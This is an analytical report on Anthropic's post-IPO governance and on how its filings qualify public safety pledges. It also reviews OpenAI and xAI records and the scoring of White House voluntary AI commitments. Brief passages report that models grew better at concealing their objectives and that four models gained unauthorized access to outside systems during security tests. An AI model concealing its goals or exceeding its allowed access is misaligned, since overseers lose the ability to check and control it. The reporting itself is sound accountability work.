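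| Other matters put to a general vote | The Founder LLC, through its 50.1% |
| Certain limited matters | Employees also vote, through Class E |
| Choosing new trustees | The existing trustees |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the final prospectus requires an extra approval for one of the trust's four seats. If whoever gives that approval withheld it, the trust would have only three directors, the same number as the founders. Anyone who relies on the trust's majority needs to know who gives the approval and whether they can refuse it without a reason.

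Investors no longer elect their own director. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that an investor-elected director would represent their views on the board "into the future", but the founders' share now determines who fills that seat too. Amazon and Google, with 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the offering, hold non-voting Class N stock.

The founders also have some influence over the trust itself. According to Zinner, the trustees must give the board's Nominating and Governance Committee advance notice of new appointments. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, noted that Daniela Amodei sits on this committee, which does not need to be independent under Nasdaq's rules for companies with a controlling stockholder. The notice gives a founder an early opportunity to argue against a candidate, but not a veto.

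Only one of the original five trustees, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still serving in October 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees at that time as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. The original group included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization. Mowshowitz thinks the trust now looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic still describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields. Whether any trustee must have AI safety expertise depends on the trust agreement.

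### When the founders' share lapses

Lichtenberg reports that Class F ends when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the Founder LLC for 90 days, so five would have to leave. Selling or giving away stock does not affect this, and each founder has pledged to donate 80% of theirs. A founder could therefore keep a say in the controlling vote while owning almost no stock.

Until then, fewer people control the share after each departure. The founders vote it by majority, so four people decide while all seven remain, and two decide when only three are left. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If Class A holders split 60-40, the whole vote would also be 60-40, so a deadlock among the founders would leave the decision to ordinary stockholders.

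Class T has no end date, so the trust would outlast the founders' control. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. Class A stockholders would then elect the other directors. Once Class F is gone, the board also divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder.

The filing also covers the possibility that the trust loses its stock. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if the Class T stock passed to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission. The remaining constraint would be the PBC balancing duty, which courts would rarely enforce against an informed board.

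### What the override requires

In the override that Mowshowitz found in the registration statement, the founders would act through Class F and the employees through Class E, which Anthropic issues to employees but not to co-founders. On this reading, the override works only if a majority of the remaining founders agree on how to vote their share, the employees vote the same way, and the question is among the "certain limited matters" on which Class E can vote.

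Employees can vote on few matters through Class E. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described Class E as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Popular AI describes its votes as covering specified protections. If the founders cannot override the trust without Class E, though, the employees decide any conflict in which the founders and the trust both refuse to give way.

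Mowshowitz's list of takeaways names the two groups but gives no percentages. A summary of this kind establishes who can act together, but not how hard it is. The registration statement refers readers to its sections "Our Governance Structure and Its Goals" and "Description of Capital Stock", and the charter is the binding text. A checker should look there for:

- the percentage of Class E votes that an override needs, and whether it counts every share or only the votes cast;
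- whether each employee has an equal vote;
- whether people who have just joined or left can vote, since managers decide who is an employee;
- what the override can do, which might be to cancel one decision, remove a trustee, reduce the number of Class T directors or end the trust;
- whether the 2023 failsafe for stockholders survives beside it, and in which document.

The answers can change the verdict. The founders would face a serious obstacle if an override needed two-thirds of all employees, but not if it needed a bare majority of the votes cast in a ballot called at short notice.

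The last item on the list matters because the founders also own ordinary stock. Each had about 240 million Class A shares at the time of the filing, roughly 1.7 billion in total. At the offer price the company had about 18 billion shares. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund held about a third of those as Class N, so the founders owned at least 14% of the Class A stock. Adding that to Class F gives them about 57% of the general vote:

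50.1% + (14% × 49.9%) ≈ 57%

If a stockholder failsafe counts Class F, the founders could therefore reach a simple majority on their own. They would need a little under a quarter of the other votes to reach two-thirds, and about 65% of them to reach 85%, the figure in the older certificate. No one else could reach any of these thresholds without the founders.

### A worked case: replacing the chief executive

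Suppose all seven board seats are full and the extra approval for the trust's fourth director has already been given. The trust's four directors conclude that Dario Amodei is releasing models too quickly and want a new chief executive, but all seven founders object.

**The trustees cannot dismiss him.** Under the registration statement, they have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI points out. They can advise their directors and replace those who disagree, but the directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders and must reach their own judgment. The trustees can also request information from the company. In 2023 Morley and colleagues described this right as broad, with exceptions for confidential customer data and for clearly unreasonable expense or effort.

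**The board can dismiss the chief executive by four votes to three, so the trust's directors prevail at this stage.** Under Delaware law, a majority of the directors present normally decides, unless the charter or bylaws set a higher number. The founders' 50.1% counts only in stockholder votes, and the board appoints the chief executive.

An empty trust seat would change the result, because the six remaining directors would split three to three and the motion would fail. If the new charter has kept the chief executive's tie-break, Amodei probably could not use it, because the vote would be about his own job. The motion would pass three to two if he left the meeting, but it would fail if he stayed and abstained, because three votes are not a majority of the six directors present.

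**The founders cannot reverse this with Class F stock alone.** They can replace the three directors the trust does not control, but that gives them only three votes on the board. Adding seats would not help, because Class T directors must make up a majority of the authorized board. The board would have to propose any charter amendment, and the trust's directors hold a majority of its seats. Delaware law also normally gives a class of stock its own vote on a change that harms its special rights, and the trust owns the only Class T share.

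The founders and employees together can overrule the trust if they meet the charter's conditions, but that alone might not restore Amodei as chief executive. Unless the override can directly cancel the board's decision to dismiss him, the founders would first have to reduce or end the trust's power over its board seats, then elect new directors, who could reappoint him. Meanwhile, the new chief executive would be running the company and would influence who is hired and who leaves. If the employees refuse to support the founders, the dismissal stands.

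**A court may have to decide whether the vote was valid.** The trustees could argue that Class E may not vote on the question, or that the founders had not reached a majority. The founders could claim that the trustees had abandoned the trust's purpose. Under the trust agreement, the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. The AI Lab Watch analyst first suspected that this clause was a loophole, but reported in the LessWrong version of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that an independent person had called it normal in Delaware and relevant only if the trust breaks its rules. The analyst had not verified this.

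| Stage | Who prevails | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees ask for a new chief executive | Nobody yet; they can only advise and choose directors | Charter and trust agreement |
| Board vote, all seats full | The trust's directors, 4-3 | Bylaws, charter and Delaware law |
| Board vote, one trust seat empty | Amodei, unless he leaves the meeting | The same documents |
| Founders vote Class F alone | The trust | Charter |
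| Founders and employees vote together | The founders, if they meet the conditions | Charter, and the trust agreement if they want to end the trust |
| Lawsuit over the vote | Whichever side followed the text | Delaware courts |

Each side would also have informal power. Even without Class E stock, Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023. The formal vote gives them an alternative to leaving. It could also help the trust, because a failed override would show that the founders lacked the staff's support.

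### Two readings of founder control

Anthropic's filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". On that view, Class F protects the trust from the people most likely to want to abolish it, because any override that depends on the general vote needs the founders' support. Otherwise, funds that bought shares at the listing could eventually have assembled a majority and elected three directors, and might also have gathered the supermajority for the 2023 failsafe, if it still existed. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* concluded that the founders' shares and the trust "point the same way".

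That argument is sound as far as investors are concerned. The founders' pledges to give away most of their wealth strengthen it, since people who keep less of the money have less reason to put profit first.

On the opposite reading, the founders are the people the trust is supposed to supervise. Two of them are the chief executive and the president, and Anthropic's own 2023 example concerned its leaders' incentives. The original failsafe required a large majority of stockholders, who would rarely all agree. The new coalition begins with seven colleagues who have worked together for years, and its other members report to them. Trustees who expect to be overridden may also avoid a confrontation, so the clause could weaken the trust even if no one uses it.

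OpenAI's investors and employees have no vote that can end the Foundation's appointment right, but almost all of the Foundation's directors also run the company. Anthropic's trustees are a separate body with no stake in the company and would find it easier to disagree with its executives, but they are also easier to override.

The listing made Anthropic's mission harder for outside investors to remove, but it probably also made the trust a weaker check on the founders than a right to elect four of seven directors suggests. The trust can still win a dispute with them, provided it keeps its seats filled and enough employees don't side with the founders.

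## What investor and tax filings reveal

Anthropic's registration statement showed that the founders and employees can together overrule its trust, a limit that the company's 2023 announcement did not describe. Filings are useful for checking a concession because they often contain details like this. A company may have to compensate people who buy its shares if it misleads them, but it usually risks much less by exaggerating in a blog post.

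### Why companies write carefully for investors

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) contained a false statement about something important, or left out a fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care.

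Damages for a serious error in an IPO filing can be as high as the price the public paid for the shares, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Lawyers therefore search each draft for promises the company might not keep. They change "will" to "intend", add conditions, and list the ways a plan could fail. If a filing is worded more weakly than the announcement, the company has probably kept the right to do less than it announced.

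Section 11 covers false statements, and breaking a promise does not make the original statement false. If a company writes that it intends to publish a safety report every year, and means it, dropping the report two years later gives investors no claim under Section 11. Repeating a concession in a filing therefore rarely creates a duty to keep it. The filing mainly shows what the company was willing to state when it could be sued for false statements.

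### Comparing a promise with the filing

The comparison starts with a dated copy of the public promise. The next step is to search the filing for the promise's distinctive words, including in the risk factors, the section where a company lists what could go wrong. A company may describe its mission warmly in the opening pages and give the conditions a hundred pages later. The verb, scope and conditions of the two texts then lead to one of four results:

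- Confirmation: the filing repeats the promise in words at least as firm.
- Qualification: the filing adds a condition, narrows the promise or uses a weaker verb.
- Contradiction: the two statements cannot both be true.
- Omission: the promise does not appear in the filing and is only as strong as the announcement that contains it.

Applied to Anthropic's registration statement of October 26, 2026, the method gives these results:

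| Public promise | Wording or position in the filing | Result | Who could enforce the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritize humanity's benefit | "Required to balance" it against other interests | Qualification | Stockholders with a large enough holding |
| Show progress toward the mission | The company chooses the measures | Qualification | Stockholders, but only for the report that the law requires |
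| Slow down AI development | Only together with the rest of the industry, as Mowshowitz reads it | Qualification | Nobody |
| Put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund | "We contributed" the shares | Confirmation | Nobody outside the company |
| Add more stock to the fund | The board "may, in its discretion" | Qualification | Nobody |
| Founders give away 80% of their wealth | Voluntary and revocable, and limited to Anthropic stock | Qualification | Nobody |

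### The mission and its measurement

According to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, Anthropic's founding commitment is "to prioritize humanity's benefit" as it develops AI. The only obligation Anthropic describes on the cover of its filing is the statutory duty to balance, which ranks no goal first. Elsewhere Anthropic uses softer wording, writing that "we strive" to bring humanity safely into an era of transformative AI and that its trust "is intended to operate" as an independent body.

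The experts the Associated Press (AP) consulted thought Anthropic had kept wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Few precedents exist. The AP story lists the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems among the publicly traded public benefit corporations, all much smaller than Anthropic.

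Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* measures the company's success under five "pillars" and ends with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes that "we owe the public an honest accounting" and promises to publish the report every year, twice as often as Delaware law requires. She uses the word "will", but a company can drop a promise made only in its own report.

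The pillars are also hard to use as a test. One is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", and another is that AI safety becomes "a universal practice backstopped by law". Both describe the state of the whole world, so Anthropic could do everything right and still not bring them about, or others could do most of the work of achieving them. Amodei acknowledges this for some of the goals, writing that they depend on partners and governments.

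Her examples of progress include more than 33,000 serious security flaws that cyberdefenders found with Claude, and an Ebola situation report that now takes under an hour instead of up to a day. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results (Chakravorti 2026, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). That is a little harsh, since a faster Ebola report is a result. But Anthropic chose the examples afterwards, and counting successes can't reveal failures. A stricter test would set a target in advance that the company might miss, such as a maximum rate of serious incidents.

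### Slowing down alone

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called in two essays for the industry to "pace the frontier". The second essay proposes principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Someone who read only the title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, could take it as a promise that Anthropic will slow down.

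In a close review of the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company whether or not its rivals did, but would take the other steps only if the whole industry did. The review also describes recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

The filing qualifies the essays but doesn't contradict them, and both can be sincere. A company can want a speed limit for everyone and still refuse to slow down while others continue, much as a business can favor a higher tax without volunteering to pay it. An accurate headline would be that Anthropic supports a common limit and has not promised to slow down alone. This account of the filing relies on Mowshowitz's summaries, so a reporter who wants to quote Anthropic should find the original sentence and check its verb.

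Anthropic also warns investors that model capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The word "may" makes this a warning and not a plan, but it shows that Anthropic considered the possibility and did not promise to stop if it happened.

### Five percent of the stock

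On October 18, 2026, Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund and wrote that 5% of its shares "will be committed today", subject to stockholder approval. Eight days later, it wrote in a filing that "we contributed 846,840,960 shares" of non-voting Class N stock. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compared the two texts and found no mention of a stockholder vote in the filing. The texts are consistent, since a private company can obtain its stockholders' written consent within days, but the filing doesn't show whether Anthropic did so.

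A completed transfer is firmer than a pledge, and at the $83 offer price the shares were worth about $70 billion. But the fund that received them is an LLC that Anthropic wholly owns, so the shares have not left the group. For accounting purposes, they do not count as outstanding while the fund holds them. Until Anthropic's board approves a governance structure, the board decides what the fund distributes. The shares may also be "transferred or donated to a third party, or otherwise sold".

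Anthropic explained that an LLC would make it easier to switch between different forms of giving. That is a reasonable advantage, but an LLC offers less legal protection than an independent charity. Anthropic could not have taken back shares it had given to a charity, and a state attorney general could have acted against their misuse. The owner of an LLC can normally rewrite its rules or close it. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its support. No outside beneficiary therefore has a current claim, whatever the shares are worth.

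News reports of "at least 5%" depend on later additions. Under the filing, the board "may, in its discretion" issue up to another 2% each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the offer price. The closing price must have been above the threshold on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days. The first three milestones are therefore:

| Share price | Most the fund could have received |
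|---|---|
| $124.50 | About 7% |
| $186.75 | About 9% |
| $280.13 | About 11% |

The announcement called these steps "valuation milestones". The filing uses the share price, which is a stricter measure because a company can raise its total valuation by selling new shares without its share price rising. Even if the price reaches every milestone, the board can decline to add anything.

Anthropic also announced that the fund's equity would not pay for lobbying or political donations. Token Runner found that the filing does not include this, so the promise depends on the announcement alone.

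### The founders' 80%

The pledge by Anthropic's founders has become narrower as the documents have become more formal. The Associated Press reported that the founders would donate 80% of their "wealth", while Anthropic's October announcement referred to their "equity holdings". According to the filing, each founder has pledged to "dedicate" 80% of their "personal equity in Anthropic" to philanthropy, which excludes money made elsewhere. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, with uncertain timing and recipients.

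Sataua valued the pledge at about $79 billion, based on the share price in Anthropic's last private funding round. At the offer price, 80% of the founders' 1.69 billion shares was worth about $112 billion. The word "dedicate" is looser than "donate". A founder could fulfill the pledge through a private foundation or a donor-advised fund and keep a say in when and where the money goes.

Courts sometimes enforce a pledge to a particular charity, especially if the charity has relied on it. The founders have named no recipient, so no charity could sue. Investors could not complain either, because the filing disclosed that the founders might change their minds. A founder who gave nothing would face embarrassment and perhaps pressure from colleagues.

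This affects Anthropic's announcement that "roughly 20%" of its shares will be dedicated to the public good. Anthropic did not break the figure down, but its share counts allow an estimate. The new fund accounts for 5 percentage points. The founders' pledged shares account for about 8, measured against the total that Anthropic used to calculate the fund's stake. That leaves about 7 for employees' pledges and the company's matching shares. About two-fifths of the 20% therefore depends on pledges that the seven founders can withdraw.

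The best evidence for the matching program is the $541 million in expenses that Anthropic recorded for it in 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses. A cost already reported in a company's accounts is much harder to take back than a pledge.

### What 69,800 words of risk reveal

Mills reported that Anthropic's risk factors contain about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's registration statement. Much of the press coverage treated them as startling. Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that this kind of worry exists "within our organization". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted a less dramatic admission. Anthropic says its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" because the models perform a growing share of its research, including safety research,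 and have become better at concealing their objectives.

That passage qualifies any public promise to release models only after careful testing, because Anthropic can run every test it promised and still learn less from the results.

Mowshowitz had nearly the opposite impression of the same document, that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and also playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. The length of the risk section doesn't settle the disagreement, since much of it covers ordinary subjects such as debt and customers. The point about costs matters more for a concession. A company that expected to give up a lot of revenue for safety would have a legal reason to warn investors, so a muted warning is some evidence that it doesn't expect to. The warning may also be muted because the document has to persuade people to buy the shares.

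Chakravorti objects that the prospectus covers harm only when it might become a cost to Anthropic. He compared it with a 103-entry register of AI harms that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and does not mention the loss of skills among people who depend on it. He proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" on how its products could harm everyone else. His account of what a prospectus is for is fair. A filing can show which promises a company has hedged, but it is a poor source on whether the public needs those promises.

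Risk factors are most useful when they describe events that have already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for warning that privacy flaws could harm its business when it allegedly already knew of one in its Google+ social network. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Companies therefore have a reason to report known problems as facts, though a warning that something "may" happen is not an admission that it has. Anthropic reported as fact in its filing that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems during security tests.

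### Google, OpenAI and xAI

Google's 2004 prospectus included its nonbinding motto in a letter from the founders. Under the heading "Don't be evil", they wrote that a company that does good things for the world would serve shareholders better in the long term, "even if we forgo some short term gains". This helped the founders, because investors who had read it had little reason to complain if Google later passed up a profit. In 2018, without needing anyone's consent, Google removed the motto from the opening of its code of conduct and left one mention at the end.

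Courts rarely treat such language as a statement of fact. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit that Hewlett-Packard investors brought after the chief executive broke the company's ethics code, ruling that the code was "inherently aspirational". The Google letter was more specific in one passage, where the founders wrote that they intended to give a new foundation "approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form". Outsiders can check this figure, like Anthropic's 5%, but "intend" and "in some form" left Google to decide how and when to give.

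Nonprofits don't sell shares, but they file a tax return, Form 990, which the public can read. An officer signs it under penalty of perjury, and one line asks for the organization's mission. OpenAI's answers have changed:

- In the return for 2016, its goal was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities".
- The return for 2018 no longer mentioned open sharing.
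- In the return for 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", still unconstrained by a need for financial return.
- In the return for 2024, it was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". The words "safely" and "unconstrained" were gone.

Dropping safety from the mission line on its tax return did not change OpenAI's legal purpose, which is set out in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The newest wording is also close to that of the OpenAI Charter, which dates from 2018. The removal of the phrase about financial return is more informative because it matches a real change. By the time the 2024 tax return was due, the nonprofit had given up the profits above the caps and taken an ordinary shareholding. The tax returns are best used as a prompt to compare versions of the certificate, and they can appear late because a nonprofit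 can file almost eleven months after the year ends.

State business registry records can be more decisive. Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. In August 2025, CNBC reported that xAI had given up the status by May 9, 2024, according to Nevada records. The company had not announced the change. About ten weeks before that May date, Musk had first sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. Later descriptions of xAI as a benefit corporation contradicted the public record, and a registry search would have shown this.

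xAI's promises now have to be looked for in a different place. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and went public in June, so SpaceX's registration statement and annual reports have replaced xAI's own website as the strongest evidence. The useful questions are whether SpaceX mentions xAI's published safety framework at all, whether it writes that xAI "will" or "may" follow it, and whether it describes safety as a purpose or only as a cost of regulation.

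### OpenAI's draft and other gaps

Companies can submit draft filings confidentially, so the public knows little about OpenAI's June 2026 draft beyond its existence. Anthropic's notice of its own confidential draft, published the same month, shows how little a company has to reveal. Anthropic wrote that the filing gave it "the option to go public" and that it had not set the price or number of shares. Goldman Sachs leads the banks on OpenAI's offering, which investors now expect in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

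If OpenAI goes ahead with its offering, its confidential filing will become public. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, SEC procedures require a company to publish its registration statement and every earlier draft at least 15 days before its road show, the series of meetings at which it presents the offering to investors. Reading the drafts in order could show, for example, that a firm sentence about the Foundation's control in June had become conditional in the final version, a change that neither version would reveal alone. There is little time to compare them, though. Anthropic's filing of about 240,000 words became public 24 days before its shares began trading.

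Even the public version of a filing can change. Anthropic's October filing states on its first page that the information "is not complete and may be changed", and the final prospectus added the extra approval for one of the trust's board seats. Quotations should come from the final prospectus, with the October text kept for comparison.

Readers more often go wrong by treating standard wording as an admission. Almost every company warns that it may lose key staff, face lawsuits or change its policies, because such warnings are easy to include and protect it against being sued. A headline that Anthropic "admits it may" do something often describes a sentence that any technology company would include. Comparing the passage with a rival's filing is a quick check, since only the parts that differ, such as Anthropic's warning about measuring alignment, are likely to reflect the company's own situation.

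The prospectus is a summary, and the binding documents are in the exhibits. A registration statement must attach the charter, the bylaws, important contracts and any voting trust agreement. The exhibit list is the first place to look for the trust and voting agreements that Anthropic had not published in early October. SEC rules let a company black out contract terms that it considers immaterial and treats as private, without asking the agency first. The redactions usually cover prices, but a reader cannot tell whether a missing line is a price or a condition on a promise. SEC staff can demand the full text. The agency normally publishes its letters to the company, and the replies, no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. For Anthropic, that means the second half of December 2026 at the earliest.

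## Scoring companies on voluntary commitments

Many of the AI industry's best-known safety promises are not in any filing, charter or contract. Companies made them jointly at a government's invitation, and courts are unlikely to interpret them. For these promises, the most useful of the eight questions is therefore the last, about what public evidence would show that a company had broken its word.

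### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight commitments on AI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, or deliberately attack them to find weaknesses, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to guard against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments were to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

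The wording left compliance to the companies. The White House said the companies "have chosen to undertake" the commitments immediately, and the companies wrote only that they "intend" to follow them until regulations on the same issues take effect. The text sets no penalty and creates no monitor. Some of the wording is also weak, such as "work toward" for sharing information and "commit generally" for protecting children. In 2025 President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, but the pledges survived because they were the companies' own statements.

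The scope was also narrower than the headlines suggested. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", so a company that never led the industry could have argued that none of its models qualified. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best one.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose text also calls them voluntary. Nine of the companies had signed the White House list. The newcomers included xAI, Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu. The main promise was to publish a safety framework, a policy on which severe risks a company tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. That is much easier to check than a promise to protect children, because it only requires seeing whether the document exists. METR, a nonprofit that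 evaluates advanced AI models, compares the published frameworks part by part in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which it updated in December 2025. The comparison does not cover whether companies follow their frameworks.

### From a promise to a score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of these commitments. It scores all 16 signatories.

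The White House text doesn't say how to test whether a company has kept a promise, so the researchers made their own test. They split the eight commitments into 30 verbatim excerpts and turned each into a yes-or-no question, called an indicator. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to December 31, 2024, showed it had met. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so a company could raise its score by publishing more. They gathered blog posts, policies and technical reports by hand, then used the AI search engine Perplexity to look for more evidence on every company and indicator. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they checked the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1.

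Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, recording a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the other 117. Yes and no were about equally common, so random guessing would have produced agreement about half the time. The coders' agreement was roughly halfway between that level and perfect agreement, which Wang and colleagues call substantial. The coders initially disagreed on an average of seven indicators per company, and each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small gaps in the ranking mean little.

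The indicator on insider threats, meaning theft or sabotage by a company's own staff, shows how a promise changes on its way to a score:

1. The promise: companies committed to "establishing a robust insider threat detection program" that matches the protection of their most valuable trade secrets.
2. The indicator: "Insider threat detection program".
3. The criterion: the company runs such a program for its models or AI services. The word "robust" and the comparison with trade secrets have gone, probably because no outsider could judge either from public documents.
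4. The evidence: Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, indicated that it had an insider risk program. The researchers found nothing from OpenAI. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to its customers, but its documents did not make clear that it protected its own AI systems this way.
5. The score: one for Anthropic, and zero for OpenAI and Salesforce.

Anthropic received its point for a passage in its own policy, which cannot establish whether the program would catch anyone. OpenAI may have had a program even though it scored zero.

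### The results

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%). Anthropic had 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The published abstract gives an average of 52%, while other versions of the paper give 53% or 54%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | What lay behind the score |
|---|---|---|---|
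| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests for every risk on the list |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | 11 companies scored zero |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
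| Labeling AI audio and images | 4 | 92% | Companies that make neither received full marks |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | Every company described what its models can do |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |

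The highest average is partly an artifact of giving companies full marks on indicators that do not apply to them. Anthropic made no audio or image models, so it received all four points for labeling. Without those indicators it would have 20 points out of 26, or 77%. Palantir, which mainly builds software on other companies' models, gained even more. In the longer version of the paper, Wang and colleagues give it full marks for weight security because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models, yet their text lists it among the 11 companies at zero. With those points, the average for weight security is 23% instead of 17%, and half of Palantir's 14 points are for promises it had no opportunity to break. Leaving out indicators that do not apply to a company would be fairer.

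The scores also depend on how commitments are weighted. Seven of the 30 indicators cover public reporting, so companies that write thorough documentation have an advantage. When each commitment counts equally, the average score falls to 49% and Microsoft overtakes Google.

### What a score measures

The scores measure only behavior that companies have disclosed. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in full and still score zero on them. Companies can have good reasons not to disclose, since a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them. Wang and colleagues answer that each weight security indicator was met by at least one company, which suggests that others could disclose more without much risk.

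On some indicators, Wang and colleagues gave credit for any step in the right direction, even when a company's other conduct pointed the other way. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child protection organizations, although they note that it also encrypts messages end to end, so child abuse on its platforms can go undetected. They were strict on other indicators. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but received no point because it did not show that they covered the areas named in the commitment.

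The scores also don't show whether the pledge changed what companies did. Every company described its models' capabilities, which it would have done anyway to sell them. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. The first group had two more months to comply, but both groups had over 15 months before the cutoff, so the researchers think the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the pledge mostly described what those companies were already doing.

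None of these figures is a legal finding. All eight commitments are cases of "no duty" under the baseline test, so OpenAI's 17% shortfall is not a breach. The scores only rank how well companies documented things they were free to stop doing.

### Asking the companies

Another way to check voluntary promises is to ask companies what they have done to keep them. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to signatories of the White House commitments and of a 2024 accord on AI and elections. It asked each company to list its specific actions under each numbered commitment, and later published the replies.

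Amazon's reply (Schrantz, 2025) consisted of four general paragraphs and did not follow the numbering. Its passage on security concerned customers' data, not Amazon's own model weights. The reply also described work with other companies on red-teaming methods, which drew on their expertise in areas such as chemical and biological risks. Wang and colleagues had given Amazon zero for external red-teaming because they found no evidence of any. The work might not have met their criteria, but the reply shows that a direct question can reveal conduct that a search of public documents misses.

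Google responded to each commitment separately. For the commitment on model weights and insider threats, it named its security framework and an industry coalition it had helped found, but no insider threat program. For the commitment on sharing information, it listed its signing of the Seoul commitments, but making a further promise is weak evidence that it had shared information.

Replies like these have the same limitation as published documents, because the company still chooses what to disclose. The companies' 2026 promises on outside evaluators address that problem more directly.

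### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now" (quoted in full in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished products. Until then, METR had mostly reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote itself.

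Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the evaluators' access had begun. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

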